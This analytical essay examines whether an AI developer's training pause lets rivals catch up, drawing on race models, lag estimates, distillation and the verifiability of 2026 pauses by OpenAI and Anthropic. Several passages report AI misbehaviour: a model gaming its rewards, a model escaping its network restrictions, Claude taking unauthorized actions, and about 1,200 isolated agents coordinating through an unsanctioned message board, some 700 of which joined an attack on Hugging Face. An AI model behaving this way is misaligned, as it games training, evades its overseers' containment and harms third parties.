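A pause narrows the gap, but it also means that the follower faces a slower rival for a while. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm slows down when its rival does, because the rival is less likely to win in the meantime. If the leader in the table halved its speed, and the follower expected this to last until it caught up, the follower's best response would be to slow down by about 15 per cent. Once they were level, both would run at full speed. A pause could therefore slow both firms for a time before they competed intensely, and an observer who saw only the slow period might mistake it for reciprocal restraint.

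### Where the result fails or reverses

Some followers are too far behind for a short pause to matter. In the same model, a follower drops out if drawing level with the leader is worth less than the minimum it would cost. This is most likely when fixed costs are high or the prize is small. A short pause doesn't bring the follower back into the race if catching up would still cost more than it is worth.

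Luck also matters. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and a rival can affect it only in the first stage. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) concluded that a follower stays in only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. If it can never jump ahead, it drops out even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds risky moves, and a follower that isn't far behind keeps going in the hope that one of them will succeed. AI seems closer to this last case, since a lab with fewer chips can still stumble on a better training method.

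All these models also assume a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a race has a defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. The patent models therefore fit AI companies better if the companies are racing to automate research than if they are competing for customers year after year.

A narrower gap between bitter rivals can reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. In the model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before using the technology. A capable and very hostile follower may gamble while still behind because it has little to lose, so letting it catch up lowers the risk for everyone.

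### Speeding up by taking less care

A lab can also go faster by skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

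When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent with a lead of 0.6 and 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2. At half that enmity, a lead of 0.6 is completely safe, while a lead of 0.2 still carries a 60 per cent risk. The model keeps the capability gap fixed, so it doesn't include a pause, but it does show the danger of resuming work with a smaller lead, which is that the leader itself would cut corners on safety.

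In much of this model, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. Take two teams at full enmity whose capabilities can range from 0 to 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, a close race is enough to make them take risks, however strong they are. An announced pause could do harm in this way if it shows a follower that the race is closer than it thought.

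This effect depends on how hostile the teams are and how much safety affects the result. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk falls from 78 to 67 per cent when each team knows its rival's capability as well as its own.

The model also makes the strong assumption that the highest score always wins a research race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use probabilities instead. A state that outperforms its rival by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 2, and 88 per cent when m is 20. A state therefore gains far more by sacrificing a little safety when m is 20 than when it is 2.

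Revealing capabilities then leads rivals to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut back on safety if they discover they are close. With the settings in the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. People who expect AI to start improving itself soon therefore have reason to assume a high m and worry more about what a visible pause reveals.

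Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which revealed that the race was close. The United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off such a race. These cases fit the model, but one example of each situation is weak evidence, and the cases also differed in other ways.

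A third case, the race for long-range missiles, is harder to reconcile with the idea that distant followers give up. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe that the Soviet Union was well ahead, but the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned that it was ahead, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American response to private information, because the Soviet Union never proved its claims. Fear is at least as plausible an explanation, since a country that expects a rival to threaten it may race from far behind, whatever its odds of coming first.

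### Models in which a firm can stop

None of the models so far lets the leader stop because of the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, adds this choice. Two firms develop at the same speed until one stops, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. Progress raises a firm's own profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk disappears when both have stopped.

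After one firm stops, the other compares the percentage gain in profits from continuing with the chance of losing them altogether. If another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 2 per cent but has a 3 per cent chance of ending them, it stops at once. If the gain is 5 per cent and the risk is the same, it carries on. The model assumes that a stronger rival makes a firm's own progress at least as valuable as before, in proportion to its profits. One firm's stop therefore never increases the other's incentive to advance, whereas drawing level does in the patent races. This assumption accounts for some of the optimism in the model's results.

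The optimism also requires each firm to notice quickly when the other stops. If they notice too slowly, both may race forever, even though both would have stopped if they could see each other clearly. Even when they notice fairly quickly, each would rather stop second. A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, if the unit of time is a year, racing forever is worth 1.18 times a year's current profit, stopping together is worth 10 times, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 times. If the rival would see a stop immediately, stopping first is worthwhile when the chance that the rival will follow is at least about 5 per cent. If the rival would take two years on average to notice, the chance has to be at least about 17 per cent. These thresholds are low because the example assumes a very high disaster rate, on average one a year if the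 race continues.

Fudenberg and Koh also conjecture, but have not proved, that stopping could backfire. If a second firm near the frontier adds to the danger, the first firm to stop makes the race safer for the one still running, which might then race for longer.

Their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to the pauses of 2026 because it lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant rate, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced firm is ahead of that research. An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by changing course alone. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. When the risk is high, a firm would rather slow down than race forever, even if its rival never slows. When the risk is moderate, it is stable for both to race or for both to hold back, as in the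 assurance game.

In one of their examples from this middle range, the leader is slightly ahead and slows to half its maximum speed, matching the pace of safety research. The follower races until it catches up. If it then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The follower behaves the same way in both cases until it draws level, so catching up can lead to either cooperation or continued racing.

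*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the fear of coming second drives both sides to deploy early however large the possible catastrophe is. The disaster would hurt everyone equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving first and waiting to be beaten. Suppose a company thinks that somebody will build a dangerous system anyway, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster whoever does it. The company faces the same risk either way, so it might as well try to build the system first.

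The two approaches disagree about whether one company's restraint makes the disaster less likely. Fudenberg and Koh assume it can, because one firm's stop may lead the other to stop too. That seems right when there are two frontier firms and each can see what the other is doing, but it is harder to believe as the number of capable followers grows, since any one of them could cause the disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

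### Telling fear from opportunity

The sprint example assumed an opportunistic follower, one that wants the prize. A defensive follower may not care about winning, but would lose 100 if the leader won. Suppose that while the leader races, a sprint lowers the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent. The sprint costs 10 and reduces the follower's expected loss by 20, so the defensive follower sprints, as the opportunist does. Suppose the leader then stops, and the follower thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the leader will restart and win. A sprint that halves this chance reduces the expected loss by only 5, so it is no longer worth 10. The opportunist can still win 100, and its sprint may be worth more than before.

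Some races have started for defensive reasons. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Yet the American project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, when the war with Japan had given it another purpose. A follower that started out of fear may similarly have investors, staff and customers who want it to continue after the fear has gone.

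AI executives describe their own motives as defensive. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. An opportunist could have given the same answers without risk, because competitors were not all about to pause. *Against racing to AGI* lists four main assumptions behind the case for racing, including the belief that someone else is racing or is likely to race in future. A temporary pause by one company does little to change the belief that someone else is likely to race in future.

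Better evidence would come from what a follower does as it becomes surer that the leader has stopped. If inspectors confirm the stop and the leader extends it, a defensive follower should slow down, perhaps by postponing a scheduled training run or spending longer on safety tests. An opportunist might bring the run forward or shorten the tests. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know the follower's earlier plans and rule out other causes, such as a late delivery of chips.

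Even if the follower cut back, that would not prove it had been afraid, because in the patent model a profit-seeking follower also eases off while the leader is slow. Its behaviour after drawing level is more informative. A defensive follower has no reason to go further while the leader stays stopped, whereas an opportunist has the most to gain from speeding up at that point. The leader's return to work would be another test, since a defensive follower that had slowed down should promptly speed up again.

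A short pause can end before a follower catches up. A follower three months behind and moving at the leader's usual pace could not have caught up during Anthropic's six-week delay. It would have raced the whole time, whether it planned to stop racing after catching up or to overtake the leader.

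## How much of its lead does a developer lose by pausing?

A follower may want to overtake a paused leader and still be too slow to do it. Let L be the leader's lead in months and P the length of the slowdown in months. Let s be the follower's speed and v the speed that the leader keeps up during the slowdown, both as fractions of the leader's normal pace. When the slowdown ends, the lead is:

L − (s − v) × P

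With a lead of 3 months and a complete stop, so that v is 0, the leader is left with the following lead in months:

| Length of stop | Follower at full pace (s = 1) | Follower at half pace (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Six weeks | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Six months | −3 | 0 |

The minus sign means that the former leader is now 3 months behind. A leader loses less of its lead by slowing down than by pausing. If it works at half its normal pace for six weeks, a follower working at full pace gains only three weeks.

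The half-pace column can be misleading, because a follower that always ran at half pace would have fallen further behind if the leader had carried on. After six months the lead would have grown from 3 months to 6, so a stop that leaves the two level means the leader loses 6 months, the same as against the faster follower. The leader loses less if the follower slows down because the leader has stopped. If a follower that normally keeps pace drops to half speed, the leader loses 3 months instead of 6 during a six-month stop. A follower that gets much of its usual speed from copying the leader could slow down in this way even if it has no wish for restraint.

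### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By this method a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, so any single reading depends partly on the date it was taken.

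The same effect inflates the six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity that Barry measured for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On Epoch's index of cyber tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though Mantell and Stewart note in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that some of the scores come from only a few tests. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates Zhipu's announcement of the model to 14 August, when the OpenAI models were only four or five months old. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, counts from release dates and puts the previous generation of open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

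The choice of tests can matter more than the dates. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately. None of these figures covers finished but unreleased models. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. A training pause uses up a lab's lead in unreleased models.

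Some American followers are much closer. In October Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, against 169 for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch found that since January 2026 open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, Google's 3-point gap equals about six weeks, so a complete six-week pause by the leaders could have eliminated it.

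These measurements also give a rough value for s, since a follower whose lag stays constant is moving at the leader's pace. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, so open-weight developers have been, if anything, slightly slower than the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests instead that they are catching up. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on the length of task a model can complete half the time. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which makes s about 1.4. At those rates, open models would close Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months in about 11 months, even without a pause. A lag that has hardly changed is easier to trust than the difference between two fitted growth rates. Both estimates come from a period in which the leaders never stopped for long, so they measure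 how fast followers move while the leaders are still advancing.

### Whether followers could keep moving on their own

Followers learn from a leader's papers and products which ideas work, and this saves them failed experiments. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not fully explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January, 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count.

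The clearest evidence is of distillation, or training on the leader's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax. The labs wanted good answers to use as training examples, or large numbers of tasks for RL. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, in effect using the grades as the reward. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so it clearly valued the leader's newest work highly.

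Anthropic concluded that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on such extraction. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory in September 2026. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said it significantly shortens their timelines.

It is unclear how much slower Chinese developers would be without copying. Anthropic was accusing its own competitors, and it used the accusation to argue for limits on their supply of chips. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American technology-policy group SCSP, treats the counts as unverified allegations. It accepts that Chinese engineers have made real gains and cautions that test scores cannot separate these from the gains of copying. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to a model's quality. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000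 of the 16 million exchanges, yet AISI later counted its V4-Pro among the leading open models. However, DeepSeek may have copied more from other companies.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a harder case for the view that followers depend on copying. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Zhipu therefore had little opportunity to train on its answers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3, announced some four months later, was also strong at building such exploits. In its announcement, quoted by noze, Zhipu credits every improvement over the previous version to post-training. Zhipu could still have copied, because distilled answers can be used in post-training and it could have taken them from models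 on general sale. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Zhipu among the labs that Anthropic accused in September. But Zhipu evidently did not need general access to the first model with this ability to come close to matching it.

Better defences against distillation provide another test. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. If followers relied heavily on fresh answers from Claude, their lag should have grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the next month 64 days behind, down from 95 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. But Moonshot may have collected its data before the defences took effect, so models released in 2027 will be better evidence.

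For Chinese followers, a shortage of chips is a firmer limit. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate how much power its computers could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How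 far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this, which implies that following takes much less computing power than leading. A developer at the front has to spend computing power on the experiments that fail as well as the ones that work. So s would plausibly fall once a Chinese follower drew level and had nobody ahead to learn from. The general index that SCSP uses gives this slight support. The gap between American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. But the American labs did not pause in those months, so their own progress could explain the widening just as well.

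Suppose that copying supplies half of a follower's speed, and works only while the follower is behind. During a six-month pause, the follower would close a 3-month gap at full speed, then continue at half speed and finish 1.5 months ahead. Without its dependence on copying it would finish 3 months ahead, so that dependence saves the leader 1.5 months. In a six-week pause it would save nothing, because the follower would still be behind and could keep learning from the leader's existing models, which stay on sale. American followers have far more chips, and the distillation reports contain no accusation that they rely on Claude's answers. For them, an s close to 1 seems a sensible assumption throughout.

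### What a paused developer keeps and what it loses

A company that stops a training run rarely stops everything else. Fortune reported that OpenAI continued other research and product work during its two-week pause in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar partial pauses. In April the company froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks and scoring rules on which it trains models, for about a month. Around that time it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. After security incidents in July, it suspended higher-risk RL on unreleased models for several weeks while other work continued. In all these cases v was well above zero, though neither company has quantified it. A pause can also effectively last longer than announced. After the break-in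 at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and some needed further changes first.

Some safety work should make later training faster. During its freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, for faults that included broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. Cleaner environments should mean fewer such losses. But the improvement has to be large to make up for a long stop. A leader that stops completely for six weeks loses 1.5 months of its lead over a follower that keeps working at full pace. If the leader then works 5 per cent faster than before, it needs 30 months to recover that lead, and at 20 per cent faster it needs seven and a half.

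Safety work can also slow the leader down. OpenAI's monitoring has a computing overhead of about a fifth, which the company will not bill to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitoring covered all of OpenAI's work, and progress depended only on computing power, the company would run at 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of its normal pace. It would then lose a month of lead every six months, twice the loss from a complete two-week stop. The real loss must be smaller, since plenty of work falls outside the monitoring and a competitor that adopts the same safeguard slows down too.

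At an assumed $2 an hour each, 100,000 idle chips would waste about $67 million in two weeks. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. A paused developer can avoid most of the waste from idle chips by giving them other work. But it can't save unused chip hours for later, and later hours will be worth less because the same cluster will make up a smaller share of the world's capacity. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a cluster that stays the same size loses about 45 per cent of its share in six months.

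The loss of customers comes later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said during the August pause that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes how little slack the company had. Its revenue had grown 18 per cent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was so far behind Anthropic, which had taken in more than $11.5 billion.

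An outdated model hurts a developer more when cheaper models are nearly as good. Mozilla found that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take less than eight hours, so only customers with longer tasks have a strong technical reason to pay for the leader's model. A developer that loses customers may also lose useful training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed labs will pull ahead by applying RL directly to user feedback.

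Researchers who joined to build the world's strongest model may also leave for a lab that is still trying to. They would take their knowledge with them, so a single resignation can lower v and raise s. In Amodei's experience, responsible practices attract recruits, which is a reason to expect some researchers to move the other way.

### When AI does more of the research

The formula measures the lead in months, but a month's lead gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose research speeds up as the models assisting it improve, and its speed doubles every 12 months. A developer with a 3-month lead then works about 19 per cent faster than its follower. If it pauses for six weeks and the follower doesn't, that advantage falls to 9 per cent. If research speed instead doubles every three months, the developer starts out twice as fast as its follower, and the same pause cuts its advantage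 to 41 per cent. The pause shortens the lead by a month and a half in both cases, but the speed advantage that would help the developer pull away again shrinks much more in the second.

It is unclear how close AI research is to the faster case. Mantell and Stewart describe an October 2026 test in which Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis, but none could reliably meet Epoch's standards, and they were weak at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Epoch's work differs from training a frontier model, but the result suggests that the pace of research still depended heavily on people, and that a follower without access to the best closed models had less capable AI help.

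As models take over more of this work, v will depend increasingly on whether a pause covers their use inside the company. A leader that stops training but keeps its best model working on research may lose little speed. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before it uses a new model for such research slows it little while its staff can work almost as well with the old one, but slows it more the better the new model is.

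## How can competitors tell whether a slowdown is real?

A competitor that hears about a pause has to work out whether the leader has really stopped and whether it intends to stay stopped. The follower's trust, written as p in the assurance game, depends on both. The leader could lie about having stopped, or it could really stop but for a reason that will be gone in two weeks.

### What shows from outside

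Public statements are the quickest evidence, but they are easy to misread. On 30 November 2026, two articles described the same essay by Amodei differently. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company was putting off training by at least six weeks, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new models. A competitor that relied on the second article would have watched for a pause in releases when the delay was in training.

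Even an accurate report of a delay depends on a plan that only the company has seen. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), an automated news summary, gives the old and new dates for the pre-training run, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the run would have been ready to start in November.

Release dates are public, but they reflect training that finished some time earlier. OpenAI announced in August that it had slowed training, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. The launch was compatible with a real pause, since Altman had said the delay would affect later models. A gap in releases some months later would be just as hard to interpret, because either the pause or a disappointing model might have caused it.

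Competitors can see some staff moves in job advertisements and professional profiles, but these don't show how a company is using its chips. Employees matter more as possible witnesses. A company that falsely claimed to have stopped a frontier training run would need the many people working on it to keep quiet. Such a lie would be risky, because many employees of frontier companies have already spoken publicly about the pressure not to slow down. A vague claim to have paused "some" training is much safer, because no employee can show that it is false.

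Data centres are perhaps the least useful evidence, because a site still draws power and gives off heat after its chips move from training to other work. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to identify because much of it consists of a model producing answers, which is also what it does for customers. A large pretraining run is a little easier to identify because thousands of chips compute and wait in step, which makes power demand swing. A utility or landlord with detailed meter readings might notice this, but competitors don't normally have those readings.

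Outsiders could see little of the 2026 pauses. Anthropic suspended some of its RL training after security incidents in July, but *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) did not report it until the start of September. When OpenAI stopped training its newest models for a second time that month, ChatGPT and its API ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (Beijing Business Today, 2026).

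### The quiet end of a pause

The end of a pause is harder to see than the beginning. A leader that pauses for safety has good reasons to say so, because the news may reassure regulators, its own staff and competitors. It has much less to gain from announcing that it has started again. If it says nothing, competitors can't tell whether the pause has ended, and the first public sign of the restart may be a new model months later.

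OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September, five days after the incident that prompted it. It resumed RL and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* (华尔街见闻), but disclosed this 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Reuters reported the news that evening in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

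For 22 days after the pause ended, a competitor relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have thought it was still in effect. If the competitor had cut its own work to half speed in response, it would have fallen another 11 days behind in that time. The loss would have been the same even if OpenAI had an innocent reason for waiting to announce the restart. Its post describes using its strongest models to attack the new defences, and the company may have wanted to publish the results and the restart together.

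The August statement was vaguer about how its main restriction would end. OpenAI said its largest planned RL run would stay on hold until the company had more evidence of alignment. It gave no date and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### How far an announcement should change a competitor's mind

Suppose a follower is 50 per cent sure that the leader is sincere, meaning that it would stick to a pause. A sincere leader announces a pause 60 per cent of the time. An insincere one does so 30 per cent of the time, because it also wants the publicity. Out of 100 such leaders, 30 of the 50 sincere ones and 15 of the 50 insincere ones would announce a pause. Sincere leaders would therefore make 30 of the 45 announcements, so after hearing one, the follower should be 67 per cent sure that the leader is sincere.

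If pausing instead means giving up so much that an insincere leader does it only 10 per cent of the time, 30 of 35 pauses are sincere, and belief in the leader's sincerity rises to 86 per cent. These results depend on the ratio between the two rates, so rates of 6 and 1 per cent would produce the same belief as 60 and 10.

In the assurance game, the follower had to be at least two thirds sure before slowing made sense, and six sevenths sure if slowing alone would be a disaster. The cheap announcement only just reaches the first threshold, and the costly pause only just reaches the second. A follower that begins with less trust is harder to move:

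| Belief beforehand | After a cheap announcement | After a costly pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 30% | 46% | 72% |
| 10% | 18% | 40% |

If the follower initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader is sincere, even the costly pause is far too weak a signal to persuade it not to race. It would need to see something 18 times as likely to come from a sincere leader as from an insincere one. If the follower is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race however confident it is that the leader is sincere.

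Repeating a claim adds less evidence than it seems to, because an insincere company that announces a slowdown will probably also be willing to publish a blog post and give an interview about it. If the three statements were independent and each doubled the odds that the company was sincere, a competitor's belief in its sincerity would rise from 50 to 89 per cent. Since they aren't independent, the second and third add almost no evidence.

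A follower should also become less confident over time if the leader could restart without announcing it. Suppose even a sincere leader has a 10 per cent chance each week of doing so. After three weeks without news, the follower that was 86 per cent sure should be only about 62 per cent sure that the leader is still stopped, which is too low to justify slowing. OpenAI's restart went unannounced for slightly more than three weeks.

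### What makes a pause expensive to fake

The costly pause in this example is more convincing only because insincere leaders avoid it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) examined where such costs come from in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published while Toner was on OpenAI's board. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or breaks its promise. This is broader than Kydd's idea, in which the act itself is too costly for an insincere side.

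They describe four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs by making an upfront investment it can't recover, such as a large one in testing facilities. Installment costs continue into the future, for example when a company keeps letting others verify how it uses its chips. Reducible costs are also upfront, but the company can offset them over time, as it might with research that makes models easier to interpret.

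An announced pause binds the leader mainly because breaking a public promise would be embarrassing. This is a weak constraint, since the company is embarrassed only if somebody notices the restart, and restarts are hard to notice. A precise promise is more binding, because a breach is clear once discovered. If Anthropic started its delayed run within six weeks, anyone who found out could say that it had broken its word. OpenAI could start its largest run at any time and say that it now had the evidence it wanted.

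The clearest sunk cost came in September, when Beijing Business Today reported that OpenAI would not restart the run in which a model had got past its network restrictions, and would begin a new one with more alignment measures. Whatever computing went into the old run was lost. But a lab might also abandon a run because it was going badly, so the decision is weaker evidence of a real slowdown than it looks. OpenAI also wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figure, so competitors can't judge whether an insincere lab would have accepted the same losses.

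OpenAI's monitoring is an installment cost because it uses computing power for as long as it runs. Better security and cleaner training environments are closer to reducible costs, and a lab determined to win would want them anyway.

Admitting to a pause can embarrass a company. Mills and Sabin note that Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, so disclosing a pause in September was awkward. A company interested only in its image might have kept quiet.

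*Decoding Intentions* also warns that a company's other actions can obscure a signal. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a long account of the model's risks. Researchers received it well, but the paper says it did less to show the wider public that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The paper contrasts this with Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. OpenAI risked obscuring its own signal again in 2026 by launching Astra within weeks of announcing that it had slowed down.

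### Rival explanations of OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI says it slowed down out of caution. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* relays an interview in which Altman said that the decision was not about a single incident, and that the company's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than it expected. An outside investigation by METR (2026) makes this believable. Using data that OpenAI shared, METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI plainly had reason to be cautious, though this doesn't prove that caution was its only motive.

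Some more suspicious web users, quoted by 刘 in Yicai, noted that several managers had recently left OpenAI and wondered whether a safety pause would become the standard excuse for a training run that had performed poorly. Outsiders would indeed find it hard to tell the two apart. But OpenAI called its largest RL run "planned", so that run had not begun and could not have performed poorly. At most, disappointing smaller runs could have made the company less eager to start it. Astra does not look like a failure either, since demand for it soon strained OpenAI's capacity.

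A related theory is that the pause was an excuse for weak finances. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability* paired Altman's remark that it was "a good time to slow down" with a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's prospects. But the company's disappointing second quarter ended in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a pause in August could not explain it. The pause could still prepare investors for slow growth later, since they might forgive a cautious company more readily than one that had fallen behind.

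Some of the users in Yicai called safety pauses a fashionable way to promote a company. After the September pause, experts polled by the Russian radio station Business FM doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time and suspected that the announcement was partly public relations (*OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, 2026). A company about to sell shares would have an extra reason to advertise its caution or the power of its models. That explanation fits OpenAI poorly, because Altman ruled out a share sale in 2026 and gave AI safety as the reason. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, thinks that safety was only part of the reason and points to mounting losses, the cost of computing and volatile valuations. If so, sceptics have to explain why OpenAI would announce a pause to attract buyers just before deciding not to sell.

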